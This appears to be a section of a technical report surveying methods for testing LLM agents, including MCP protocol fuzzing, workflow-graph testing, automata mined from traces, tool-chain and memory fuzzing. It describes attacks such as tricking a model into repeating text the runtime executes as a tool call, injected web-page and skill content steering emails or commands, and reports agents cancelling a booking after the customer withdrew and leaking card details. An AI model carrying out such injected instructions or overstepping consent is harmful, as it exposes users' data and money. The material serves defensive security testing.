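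The SDK developers reproduced and confirmed the findings. The paper, a preprint under review, withholds exploit details until the developers have fixed the gaps, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious each gap is. For example, a malformed address in a server's record of its client may do no harm. The experiments ended on 10 July, before the new revision and its SDKs came out, so the counts don't apply to the current ones.

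### Testing sequences from a formal model

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) write a protocol as a formal model of states and transitions, along with security properties that should hold in every state. A program called a model checker then explores the model's possible states to look for counterexamples, which are sequences of steps that break a property.

A counterexample shows a problem in the model that may not exist in real software. AgentRFC therefore translates each step into a call to a live SDK and replays the sequence. For MCP, it maps seven abstract actions to requests such as `initialize`, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. The live test checks the same property that the model violated. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests against the SDKs of two protocols and official reference servers. The MCP tests included calling tools that the server hadn't declared and closing a session without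 revoking its credentials.

This approach doesn't rely on chance to reach a deep state, because the model checker supplies the whole prefix. But it requires someone to choose the properties and write an accurate model.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) shows why the replay matters. It applies a similar method to combinations of agent protocols, with 80 tests on real implementations, 18 of them on MCP's SDK. For MCP combined with A2A, which agents use to delegate tasks to each other, nine of ten behavioural findings appeared in both the specification and the software. In the tenth, MCP's session layer lacked a session check, but the HTTP layer underneath made up for it. A server that communicates with a local program doesn't use HTTP, so a tester should repeat such a test on each kind of connection.

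### Fuzzing the tools behind the protocol

A server can follow MCP exactly and still pass a dangerous argument to a badly written tool. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, tested the tools themselves. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a file tool that should stay inside one folder may read a password file elsewhere and return normally. ToFu works out what should not happen from the descriptions that tools provide for the model:

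1. It reads the tool's description and decides what each argument represents, such as a file path, a web address or a database query. A language model helps with this step.
2. It selects matching checks from a library of 74. A path described as "within the workspace", for example, gets a check that the tool never leaves the workspace.
3. It generates many calls that satisfy the tool's schema but contain hostile values.
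4. It monitors file, process and network operations for violations. Where it can't see inside the tool, it checks whether the tool accepts an input that it should have refused.

ToFu doesn't use the language model to judge the outcome, which avoids one source of variation. But when ToFu can observe only that a tool accepted a bad input, that is weaker evidence of harm than a record of the tool opening a forbidden file.

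Across 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools, ToFu found 253 verified bugs. They affected 343 tools (about 10%) on 118 servers (about 43%).

ToolFuzz, an older tool, tests other tools through an agent. According to Ananto and colleagues, a language model generates user requests from a tool's documentation, an agent carries them out, and ToolFuzz reports runtime errors and answers that a language model classifies as wrong. It checks whether tools work correctly, whereas ToFu tests their security.

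ToFu's paper also describes an attack on the step before the protocol. The attacker writes text in the format that the runtime recognizes as a tool call and asks the model to repeat it. When the model does, the runtime executes the repeated text as a call. The attack worked on six widely used agent frameworks. A server that receives such a call cannot distinguish it from a genuine tool call.

ToFu ties each violation to one call and one of its arguments, so it does not target faults that need several dependent calls. For example, one call might create a booking and return its number, a second might cancel it, and a third might wrongly refund it twice. The handles in the new revision make such chains more important, because the model now carries a server's state from one call to the next and may pass a handle that is outdated or belongs to another task.

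### A valid call at the wrong moment

Even if the airline's server passed every test so far, the booking agent's unsafe run, in which it cancels before the customer has agreed, would still consist only of valid messages in an order that MCP permits.

The server can't detect the mistake because the customer's messages go to the runtime and don't cross the MCP connection. More thorough fuzzing of the protocol layer wouldn't find it either, because the airline sets the consent rule and MCP has no equivalent.

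The new revision lets a server ask the user for consent directly. The server can respond to a tool call with a result marked `input_required`, which contains a question for the user. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. `cancel_reservation` could then require a yes before cancelling, so it would matter much less when the model called the tool.

It would also need its own out-of-sequence tests. A tester could attach a yes to the first call, before the server has sent a question, or attach a yes for one reservation to a call that cancels another. A server that keeps no session has no automatic record of its question, so it has to include an identifier in the question and check it on the retry. The tester should also check who supplies the answer, because if the runtime lets the model fill it in, the server receives a yes that the customer never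 gave.

Repeated calls also need testing. If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the new revision requires the client to send the request again with a new identifier. The server may already have carried out the first request. Repeating a cancellation might be harmless, but repeating a new booking could charge the customer twice, even though both sides followed the protocol.

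## How can a tester find an agent's hidden states and test them out of order?

Protocol testers usually start from a specification, but an agent often has none. The booking agent has a table of states only because one was written for the running example. Some developers declare an agent's states in its source code, but an outside tester may have access only to a chat window, and not to the prompt, the tools or the database.

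Such a tester can reconstruct part of the table from recorded conversations. The method comes from process mining, which uses event logs to infer how a business process runs. The tester labels what the agent does in each turn and links each label to the next. The resulting graph shows where the agent usually stops to check something and which messages lead there.

### A graph from three conversations

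Suppose a tester has recorded three conversations in which a customer asks to cancel a flight. The tester first replaces each of the agent's replies with a label for what the reply does, called an activity. "What is your reservation number?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" both become `ask_details`. The three traces are then:

1. `ask_details` → `ask_confirmation` → `report_cancelled`
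2. `ask_details` → `ask_confirmation` → `keep_booking`
3. `ask_details` → `refuse` → `ask_confirmation` → `report_cancelled`

In the second conversation, the customer withdraws her request when the agent asks her to confirm it. In the third, her first reservation doesn't qualify for cancellation, so she names another.

Next, the tester draws one node per activity and an arrow wherever one activity directly follows another. Each arrow also records how often this happened and what the customer did in between:

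| From | Customer's action | To | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ask_details` | Gives her details and a reason | `ask_confirmation` | 2 |
| `ask_details` | Gives details of a reservation that doesn't qualify | `refuse` | 1 |
| `refuse` | Names another reservation | `ask_confirmation` | 1 |
| `ask_confirmation` | Says yes | `report_cancelled` | 2 |
| `ask_confirmation` | Withdraws | `keep_booking` | 1 |

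This directly-follows graph has five nodes and five arrows. The node `ask_confirmation` corresponds to the state CONFIRMATION REQUESTED, and the arrows into it give a prefix for reaching that state. A path through the graph does not prove that the agent ever behaved that way, because the graph includes a path that none of the three conversations took, from `refuse` through `ask_confirmation` to `keep_booking`.

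### How a wrong label hides a fault

The graph's usefulness depends on its labels. Suppose a fourth customer gives her details and asks what she would get back if she cancelled. The agent states the refund, she says "OK, thanks", and the agent cancels the flight. If the tester labels the agent's answer `quote_refund`, the graph gains an arrow from `quote_refund` to `report_cancelled`, and a reader can see that the agent cancelled without asking first.

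But replies that quote a refund and replies that ask for confirmation look alike, because both describe the reservation and the money. If the labeller merges them into `discuss_cancellation`, the faulty run only raises the count on an existing arrow from 2 to 3. The customer's action on that arrow might still reveal the problem, unless the labeller also counts "OK, thanks" as a yes.

Splitting a label causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent phrased its confirmation question differently in each of the original three conversations, and the labeller gave each wording its own activity. The graph grows to seven nodes and seven arrows, each with a count of 1. A tester who writes one test per node tests the same guard three times. The graph also makes it look as if a customer can withdraw only after one of the wordings.

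### Testing through the chat window

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, turn this idea into a testing tool, AgentEval. It can only start a fresh conversation with the agent or send it a message. It looks for workflow boundaries, which this report calls guards. These are the points where a correct agent must check something before it continues.

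AgentEval works as follows:

1. It holds 12 exploratory conversations of up to six turns. The first asks what the agent can do, the next two carry ordinary tasks to completion, and the fourth repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. For the other eight, a language model reads the earlier traces and picks something they have barely covered.
2. A language model reads all the conversations, writes one shared list of activities and labels every turn. A simple program then counts which activities follow which and builds the graph.
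3. AgentEval cycles through the nodes, and a language model writes tests that disturb the conversation at each one. A test might request an action without its prerequisite, give an incomplete value, confirm too early or carry on after the task has ended. AgentEval writes up to 50 of these boundary tests per agent.
4. For each test, a language model called the runner opens a fresh conversation, follows the route to the chosen node and makes the one planned disturbance. The agent answers live, so the runner adapts its wording along the way.
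5. A separate judge, also a language model, reads the finished conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive, using criteria that AgentEval wrote in advance.

In one test of an airline agent, the runner gives a valid user ID and asks for the details of "my reservation" before either side has identified the reservation. The agent passes if it asks for the reservation number or offers to look it up, and fails if it reveals details of a booking anyway.

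The inconclusive verdict matters because a prefix may not lead to the intended state. Between 5% and 12% of the boundary runs were inconclusive, either for this reason or because they hit the turn limit or an error. Lin and colleagues ran all models at temperature 0, which reduces random variation, so prefixes may fail more often on agents run at higher temperatures.

The whole procedure, including the exploration, took between 0.6 and 1.8 hours per agent. Learning a state machine by systematic queries, as de Ruiter and Poll did for TLS, could take days of conversation. AgentEval is faster because it builds its model from much less evidence. For three of the four agents, the graphs averaged 30 to 43 activities from at most 72 replies, or about two replies per activity.

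### What AgentEval found

The four agents came from τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, and served customers of an airline, a shop, a telecom company and a bank. All four ran on the language model DeepSeek-v4-flash. The bank's agent covered more services, so it got 16 exploratory conversations of up to ten turns. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment five times.

Another language model scored AgentEval by auditing its tests. The auditor could read everything hidden from AgentEval, including the agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls. It rejected invalid tests and counted how many distinct boundaries the rest covered. Two tests counted as covering the same boundary only if they had the same workflow, rule and success criteria and a similar disturbance. A count of 46 therefore doesn't mean that the airline agent has 46 separate guards.

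Two of the faults show what a well-timed test can reveal. In the first, the runner asked the airline agent to cancel a business-class round trip for two, gave a reason, and withdrew the request in the next turn. The agent cancelled the $8,872 booking at once, without first describing the action or asking for confirmation. Here a real agent, working on a simulated booking, made the jump from IDENTIFIED to CANCELLED described in the running example.

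In the second, the runner tried to activate a replacement debit card and gave the wrong last four digits, expiry date and security code. The bank's agent responded by reading out the correct ones.

To test whether the graph was responsible for such results, Lin and colleagues compared AgentEval with three simpler ways of writing the tests. The first gave the language model a summary of the graph but no specific nodes to target. The second gave it only the traces. The third picked a random turn from the traces and prompted the model to create a disturbance there.

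| | Targets from the graph | Summary of the graph | Traces only | Random turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, distinct boundaries | 46.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 31.2 |
| Retail | 42.6 | 35.6 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Telecom | 38.8 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 28.0 |
| Banking | 42.4 | 37.4 | 39.0 | 36.2 |
| Runs with a confirmed fault, all agents and repetitions | 43 | 21 | 32 | 39 |

The upper rows are averages per repetition, and the bottom row adds up the paper's averages over all five. Targeting the graph's nodes gave the highest count of distinct boundaries for every agent. However, the counts had standard deviations of 3 to 7 across repetitions, so the lead of 0.6 over traces alone for the telecom agent is negligible.

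In the bottom row, random turns produced nearly as many runs with a confirmed fault as the graph did, and more for the airline agent (12 against 9), even though they covered the fewest boundaries. The four totals count runs rather than distinct faults, so repeated discoveries of one fault may inflate any of them. The results support the claim that the graph spreads tests more widely, but they are much weaker evidence that it finds more faults.

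### Simulated users that move at random

Random testing can also work without a model of the agent. *NEO* (Wang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, Neo, that eBay tried on its financial assistant for sellers. Before each message, Neo randomly chooses whether the simulated user will follow up, switch topic or repeat the question, what kind of intent the user will have, and how angry or pleased the user will sound. The verdict on the assistant's previous answer changes the odds. For example, a failure makes the user more likely to ask again.

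These states describe the simulated user, and Neo doesn't track the agent's state. Wang and colleagues put the number of possible sessions with n questions at n! × (|I| × |T|)ⁿ, where |I| is the number of intents and |T| the number of tones. Four intents and 21 tones would give about 500 billion sessions of five questions, but that figure overstates the variety because many of the sessions differ only in the user's mood.

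In a security test, Neo and a group of six people each produced 120 hostile questions. The people caused seven failures and Neo four, all with questions that mixed several kinds of attack. The people asked more of these mixed questions, so the failure rates on them were closer, at 21% for the people and 17% for Neo. Neo finished in about half an hour, while the people took five hours.

A second experiment tested whether Neo could hold a realistic conversation. About 32% of its multi-turn sessions contained an abrupt follow-up, such as a question about fees right after one about changing a bank account. Wang and colleagues count these jumps as a defect. The jumps might be useful to a tester looking for order faults, but the tester would need a model of the agent's states to know which messages had arrived out of sequence.

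Random moves also rarely get far into a workflow. Suppose a customer sends the booking agent random messages of the four kinds in the earlier table (identify, ask to cancel, confirm and withdraw), and the agent responds as that table specifies. After five messages, only 9% of the conversations have reached CANCELLED. A tester who knows the prefix can reach that state in three messages and then try a second confirmation.

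### How a low false-alarm rate fits with 43 confirmed faults out of 81

For AgentEval's boundary tests, Lin and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.03 to 0.07. They also report that manual review confirmed only 43 of the 81 runs in which the auditor concluded that the judge had correctly detected a fault. The two results are compatible because they have different denominators.

The auditor compared each of the judge's verdicts with its own assessment of the agent:

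| | Auditor: the agent was at fault | Auditor: the agent was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | True positive (81 runs) | False positive |
| Judge: pass | False negative | True negative |

The false-alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false positives and TN the number of true negatives. It covers only the runs in the right-hand column, so it excludes the 81 runs, which are all in the left-hand column. The researchers compared the conversation and tool calls in those 81 runs with the policy and confirmed a fault in 43 (53%).

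The published averages imply roughly 750 true negatives and 35 false positives over all agents and repetitions, a false positive rate of between 4% and 5%. Even if all 38 unconfirmed runs were false positives, the rate would rise only to about 9%, because the agents behaved correctly in most runs.

A developer investigating failed tests needs to know what share of them contained a confirmed fault. Of about 116 failed runs, 43 contained a fault confirmed by a person, which is only a little over a third. The manual review also does not cover faults that both the judge and the auditor missed.

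The researchers checked the auditor only in a limited way. Before the experiments, they compared its decisions with an expert's on 26 functional tests for the airline agent. Its list of covered behaviours overlapped with the expert's by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison did not include judgements of whether the agent had made a mistake.

### Faults planted on purpose

Since the agents contained few real faults, Lin and colleagues also planted some and counted how many AgentEval detected:

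| Planted fault | Number planted | Detected on average |
|---|---|---|
| A reply in a finished conversation, edited to contain a wrong value or a skipped check | 89 | 74.3 (83%) |
| A changed rule in the agent's policy | 32 | 28.0 (88%) |
| A tool that returns or writes wrong data | 29 | 17.0 (59%) |

The broken tools were hardest to detect, especially in the shop, where AgentEval caught only 43% of them. The shop's agent often worked out the right value from the context and ignored the tool's wrong one. At other times it noticed a problem and transferred the customer to a person, and the judge called the run inconclusive. Because the agent coped in both cases, these misses reflect the limited evidence in the conversation more than any oversight by the judge.

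The planted faults were also fairly easy targets. The researchers started from tests that they had checked by hand and the agent had passed, and they designed each fault to be visible in the conversation and relevant to the test. The percentages therefore apply when a suitable test already exists, and they don't show how often 12 short conversations would lead to one. A judge that reads only the chat can't catch a tool that refunds the wrong amount while the agent reports the right one.

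### Learning an automaton from tool calls

A developer has the agent's logs as well as its replies, and tool calls need less interpretation than prose. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learned finite state machines (automata) from twelve public datasets of agent traces, covering coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks. Each dataset held between 184 and 8,337 traces.

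Fixed rules supply the labels. In the customer-service data, a tool call gets the name of its function, and an ordinary message gets a label for its sender and type, such as "text from the user". The construction then has three steps:

1. Put all the traces into a tree, in which two traces share a branch for as long as their labels agree.
2. Merge all the nodes of the tree that end in the same label.
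3. Delete any transition that occurred only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result is a directly-follows graph with a start state and one state per label. The τ²-bench airline data has 17 labels, so its graph has 18 states.

Cho and colleagues compared this method with older learning algorithms. They measured fitness, the average share of a new trace's steps that the automaton can follow. On the airline data, the results were:

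| Method | States | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by last label | 18 | 1.000 |
| Alergia | 23 | 0.999 |
| k-Tails (k = 1) | 38 | 0.973 |
| RPNI, stopped after two minutes | 6,506 | 0.844 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |

RPNI and EDSM normally need examples of impossible traces, and a log contains none. As a result, RPNI merged too few states, and EDSM merged them all into one. That single state accepts any sequence, so EDSM's perfect fitness score is, on its own, little evidence that its model is accurate.

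A useful automaton must also reject sequences that the agent wouldn't produce. Merging by last label rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. It did worse on traces with a single step removed, accepting 23% of them in the airline data and 39% in the telecom data. This is a worrying weakness for safety testing, since an agent that skips a check produces a trace with a missing step.

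The labels also don't distinguish the customer's "yes" from her "no", because both are text from the user. If she refuses and the agent cancels anyway, the sequence of labels is the same as after a "yes", and the automaton accepts it. The third step of the construction deletes rare transitions, which is sensible in a model meant for prediction, but it could also delete the one run in which the agent cancelled without asking.

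Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict which runs would fail. They measured AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used details from each state, such as the number of visits, message lengths and error rates, scored between 0.77 and 0.94 on eight datasets of real runs. Fitness alone scored about 0.50. In τ²-bench, the successful and failed runs produced the same graph, so the failed runs took the same steps as the successful ones but in different proportions.

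A simple alarm built on the automaton shows why testers should check the baseline. For a coding agent, the alarm had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.904. Because 84% of that agent's runs failed, an alarm that went off every time would have scored 0.914.

The automata were more clearly useful for predicting the next step. On all eight datasets, a language model given the automaton's likely next steps predicted correctly more often than one given typical workflows from Agent Workflow Memory, an existing method that learns from successful runs. The advantage ranged from 0.8 percentage points on the airline data to 25.3 on a set of synthetic coding tasks. A tester could use such predictions to pick messages or tool results that the agent rarely receives at a given point.

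A mined automaton may still apply when the agent's language model changes. Automata mined from one language model's τ²-bench runs could follow 96% to 99% of the steps in other models' runs on the same tasks. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the order of steps more than the language model does. The coarse labels probably also raise these percentages, since they can make two agents that handle a refusal very differently look identical.

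### When the same label has two histories

Merging by last label assumes that history before the last step doesn't matter. Suppose the booking agent always asks for confirmation before the first cancellation in a conversation but tends to skip this before the second. An automaton with one state for "looked up a reservation" combines the two cases, so the agent appears to ask only sometimes. The tester learns that the fault exists but not which prefix triggers it.

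Alergia can keep the two situations apart. It starts from a similar tree but merges two nodes only if the steps that follow them have similar statistics. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) combines Alergia with labels from a language model, which groups each of the agent's actions with the target system's response. The paper applies this method to an agent that looks for security weaknesses, with 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. The output for each machine is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability on every transition.

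Alergia produces more states, with fewer observations in each. With only 20 runs per automaton, many of the probabilities must rest on a few cases. Cho and colleagues found that features from Alergia's automata usually predicted failures less well than features from their smaller ones, which they attribute to the thinner data. Alergia also can't restore a distinction that the labels have erased, so a "yes" and a "no" under the same label remain indistinguishable.

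ATLAS doesn't compare its method with other learning algorithms. Instead, it tests whether the chains contain usable knowledge by turning them into step-by-step hints for smaller language models. One small model took control of a machine in 1 of 60 attempts without help and in 23 of 60 with hints. The hints also came with concrete commands and a mechanism against repetition, so the improvement doesn't show that the chains are accurate or complete.

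Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also reduced two of the chains, from 57 and 41 states to seven each, to make them easier to read. In one, the reduction partly merged a file important to the agent's success into a block of exploratory steps. A tester who simplifies a graph for readability can lose a crucial step this way, just as one who starts with overly broad labels can.

### What the agent did and what it should do

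All of these models describe past behaviour. If an agent has habitually cancelled without asking for confirmation, that looks normal in them, and starting to ask would look like a deviation.

AgentEval has this problem in its functional tests, which repeat workflows that the agent completed during exploration. To catch wrong values, these tests store the prices and statuses that the agent stated during those workflows. If the agent quoted a wrong price, the test treats that price as correct and would fail a corrected agent. The boundary tests depend less on past answers, because they require the agent to ask, refuse or correct the user at the disturbed step. But a language model decides what the agent should have checked at that step, without having seen the airline's policy.

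A missing arrow is ambiguous too. The three booking conversations give no arrow from `refuse` to `report_cancelled`. This might be because the agent never cancels a reservation it has just refused to cancel, or because no customer insisted. The tester can find out by re-enacting the conversation up to the refusal and then pushing for the cancellation.

A tester who does have the policy can use it to sort the arrows. An arrow that the policy forbids, such as one from `quote_refund` to `report_cancelled`, suggests that a fault has already happened, but the tester should first reread the trace to rule out a labelling mistake. Where the policy requires a check, the tester needs a boundary test even if the agent performed the check in every recorded run, because a few cooperative customers may never have given it a reason to skip the check.

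## How are unsafe chains of tool calls and stored memories found?

AgentEval's boundary tests check whether an agent acts at the right moment. An agent can do so and still use the wrong data, such as a value it copied from an unreliable web page several calls earlier or an outdated note in its memory. Testers find unsafe chains of calls by starting from the operations that can do damage and working backwards to the data that can reach them. They find memory faults by changing either the stored memory or the question and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should.

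### Four harmless calls

Suppose the booking agent can also read web pages, keep files and send email. A customer asks it to note her hotel's details and, the next day, to send the hotel her itinerary. The agent makes four calls:

1. `read_page` fetches the hotel's web page, which gives a contact address.
2. `write_file` saves the address in a trip file.
3. `read_file` loads the trip file the next day.
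4. `send_email` sends the itinerary to the address in the file.

The agent is allowed to make all four calls, and each one serves the customer's request. But anyone who can edit the web page can choose who receives her name and travel dates. Checking only the last call would miss this, because the address is well formed and she asked the agent to send the itinerary.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as a tool whose result may contain attacker-controlled content, and a sink as a tool whose call may have a security-relevant effect. Here `read_page` is the source and `send_email` is the sink. A data flow connects them if part of the source's result appears in the sink's arguments, word for word or paraphrased. The flow is direct when one call uses a field from an earlier result, and indirect when the value passes through a file, a database or the agent's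 memory.

A source can also influence a tool call that contains none of the source's content. If the hotel's page says that it accepts documents only through an upload form, the agent may call an upload tool instead of `send_email`. To detect this influence, Cai and colleagues' tool replaces the source's content with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still make the same call.

A tester who finds a path from source to sink still has to show that the source controls something it shouldn't, such as the recipient. The same four calls occur when the hotel's address is genuine, so a rule that flagged every such path would also flag ordinary work.

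Tests of single requests can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026) built its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, by turning harmful single-turn tasks into multi-turn sequences, and found that the attack success rate rose by 16.1% on average.

### How ChainFuzzer works

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, describe a tool that searches for unsafe chains in three steps:

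1. **Extract candidate chains.** ChainFuzzer reads the code of the agent's tools and looks for five kinds of operation: running a command, executing code, sending a network request, querying a database and filling in a template. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can influence the operation, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. ChainFuzzer then works backwards to the tools that could supply those inputs, and a language model discards chains that no realistic task would need.
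2. **Find a request that makes the agent follow the chain.** A language model drafts a request that names the steps in order. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and compares the trace with the chain. If the agent strayed, the language model identifies the cause, such as a missing file or a pause for confirmation, and edits only the relevant part of the request. ChainFuzzer accepts the request once the agent has followed the whole chain in five consecutive runs.
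3. **Test the sink.** ChainFuzzer places a test value where untrusted data would enter, either in the user's message or in outside content such as a web page. It then checks whether the value reaches the sink and, for most kinds of sink, whether it has an effect there. If the model refuses the value, ChainFuzzer tries other forms of it.

For the itinerary, a tester could put a marker address on a copy of the hotel's page and check whether the email goes there.

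The second step deals with unreliable prefixes, a problem in other tests of agents. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the whole chain in 27% of runs with the drafted requests and 95% with the repaired ones. However, requiring five successes in a row is not a strict test, because an agent that follows the chain in 87% of runs would pass about half the time.

For each fault, ChainFuzzer outputs the request, the test value, the trace and evidence of the effect. The trace shows where the untrusted value entered and which calls passed it on. Wu and colleagues recommend putting the guard at the sink, because prompt instructions are not a reliable control. In the itinerary example, `send_email` could reject any address that the customer hasn't confirmed.

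### What ChainFuzzer found

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, all running on GPT-5.1:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools | 998 |
| Tools that count as sinks | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a stable request | 2,213 |
| Unique vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 (82.74%) |

Nineteen of the 20 applications had at least one vulnerability. The whole search took 68 hours and about 121 million tokens.

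An automatic oracle for each kind of sink confirmed the vulnerabilities. For example, the oracle for network requests checked that the test value had directed a request to an internal or designated test address. The oracle for commands, which confirmed 121 of the 365 vulnerabilities, was weaker because it required only that the test value influence the command, not that the command have an observed effect. The researchers also checked 200 candidate chains by hand and found 183 fully correct, but this shows only that the tools do pass data to each other. The paper reports no confirmation from the applications' developers.

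The baselines were all reduced versions of ChainFuzzer:

| Version | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Complete | 365 |
| Without varying the test value | 132 |
| Without repairing requests | 96 |
| Without extracting chains | 63 |

The comparison shows that the steps depend on each other, but not how ChainFuzzer compares with other tools. The last row is unsurprising because the complete version found 63 single-tool vulnerabilities, and a version that can't look for chains could hardly find more.

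### How AgentFuzz differs

AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, aims at a single place in the code where a dangerous operation happens. It generates a request for each route through the code to that place, runs the agent, and gives each request a score:

F = αS + βD − P

- S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the component containing the sink.
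- D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance in the program's control flow from any function that ran to the sink.
- P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or the same route.

AgentFuzz picks the request with the highest score and modifies it. If the agent used the wrong component, AgentFuzz rewords the task. If a condition in the code blocked execution, AgentFuzz works out a value that satisfies it and puts that value into the request.

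Liu and colleagues set α and β to 0.5, so S, the language model's rating, can add up to 5 points, while D adds at most 0.5 to a request that is still one or more steps from the sink. The order of requests therefore depends mostly on S. D is also often zero, because agents choose many functions only at run time and the map of the code doesn't include those links. Without S, AgentFuzz found 27 vulnerabilities, hardly more than the 26 it found when it picked requests at random.

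| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One dangerous operation in the code | A sequence of tools that ends in a dangerous operation |
| Feedback | A score for how close the agent came | The reason the agent left the sequence |
| Entry point for untrusted data | The user's message | The user's message or outside content |
| Applications affected | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Vulnerabilities | 34 | 365 |

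AgentFuzz examined 828 sinks. Liu and colleagues checked all 34 of its findings by hand and judged them exploitable. They report that 23 have received CVE identifiers, which public databases use to list known vulnerabilities. LLMSmith, an older tool that relies on code analysis, found ten of the same vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

To look for missed faults, the researchers reviewed 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real vulnerability. The vulnerable application stored the user's input, which reached the sink only during a second interaction in the same conversation. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, so it can't trigger this kind of fault. If the same rate held across all the unflagged sinks, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities in total, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

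### When a correct memory goes out of date

Stored data can cause a fault even if it was correct when the agent saved it and nobody has tampered with it since. Suppose the booking agent's memory contains a note that a customer flies on Friday. She moves the flight to Saturday, and the agent adds a second note. A week later she asks when she should leave for the airport, and the agent retrieves the Friday note and answers from it, although it no longer applies.

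Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, built a fuzzer called U-Fuzz for such cases. Each test input is a pair (M, q), where M is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the memory at one moment, and q is a query. U(q, M) stands for what the tester can observe, namely the retrieved memories, their ranking and the answer. U-Fuzz changes either the query or the memory and keeps the other fixed, which gives two classes of failure:

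- In a query-related failure, the query changes from q to q′, and U(q′, M) isn't what that change calls for.
- In a memory-state failure, the memory changes from M to M′, and U(q, M′) isn't what that change calls for.

U-Fuzz makes six kinds of change. The examples below apply them to the customer's flight:

| Change | Example | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, new wording | "When do I fly?" becomes "What day is my flight?" | The agent loses the right answer or the memory that supports it |
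| New target | The question is now about her sister's flight, which is also in memory | The agent doesn't switch to the sister's flight |
| Unsupported target | The question is now about her seat, which isn't in memory | The agent gives a seat number anyway |
| Update | The flight moves to Saturday | The new note is missing from the results or ranks below the old one |
| Deletion | The tester deletes the flight note | The agent still retrieves or uses it |
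| Unrelated change | The tester adds a note about her meal | The answer about the flight, or its supporting memory, changes |

For an update, the test fails if no current memory appears in the ranking or if an outdated memory ranks above every current one.

In one of the paper's examples, a user plays tennis with friends every Sunday and later switches to every other Sunday. The question about how often the user plays stays the same. An agent fails if it still answers "every week" after the update.

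U-Fuzz runs the original and the changed input on separate copies of the memory so that neither test affects the other. Before the test, it also checks the memory's contents or operation logs to verify each change. Asking the agent whether it remembers the update wouldn't work, because the test is meant to check the agent's use of memory.

A changed input becomes a starting point for further changes if it retrieves a memory that no earlier input had reached or produces a new ranking. A deletion or a rewording can therefore follow an update in later rounds. This choice doesn't depend on whether a test failed.

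Meng and colleagues tried U-Fuzz on four memory systems, with long conversations from two benchmarks. These are the average numbers of unique failures on the LoCoMo benchmark, over three repetitions of 8,000 test runs each:

| Memory system | Random changes | Best other baseline | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 35.7 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
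| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

Results were similar on the second benchmark, where changing only the queries found more failures than changing only the memory on three of the systems. The exception was Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph that updates and deletions can rearrange.

One baseline selected inputs only by whether they reached new memories. On A-Mem, it retrieved 54% of the stored entries at least once, almost the same share as U-Fuzz (55%), but found fewer than half as many failures. Retrieving a memory once is apparently a poor test of whether the agent will use it correctly after the question or the memory changes.

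Not all of these failures led to a wrong answer. For example, the update test fails if an outdated note ranks above the current one, even if the agent answers correctly. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid the retrieved memories and judged only the final answers, and U-Fuzz still found more failures than the two baselines it was compared with.

The tests also consist of questions about past conversations, so they don't measure how often an outdated memory leads to a wrong tool call. To check for that, someone testing the booking agent could rebook the customer, ask the agent to cancel "my flight", and see which reservation number it passes to `cancel_reservation`.

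### What vulnerability counts show

A confirmed vulnerability is a specific fault for the developer to fix. The total number of vulnerabilities found is harder to interpret because it depends on many choices the researchers made.

The search method alone can make a large difference to how many vulnerabilities are found. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on the same application, Langflow. The paper's own tool found 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found three, and Agent Audit, which analyses code without running the agent, found none that the researchers could validate. The paper's headline claim that its tool found 3.67 times as many vulnerabilities as AgentFuzz matches this one comparison.

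The vulnerabilities found also depend on the choice of sinks and sources. LLMSmith listed only three functions as dangerous, which explains 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities it missed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, found 104 vulnerabilities in 11 agents by placing test content in skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code. The same text triggered only 33 of the 104 when they put it directly into the user's message.

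A vulnerability total also depends on which findings are counted as duplicates. If three different chains end in the same unguarded sink tool, one fix there might close all of them. ChainFuzzer's 365 vulnerabilities end in at most 199 sink tools, so counting each sink tool once would cut the total by at least 45%. Wu and colleagues call the 365 unique but don't give their rule for identifying duplicates.

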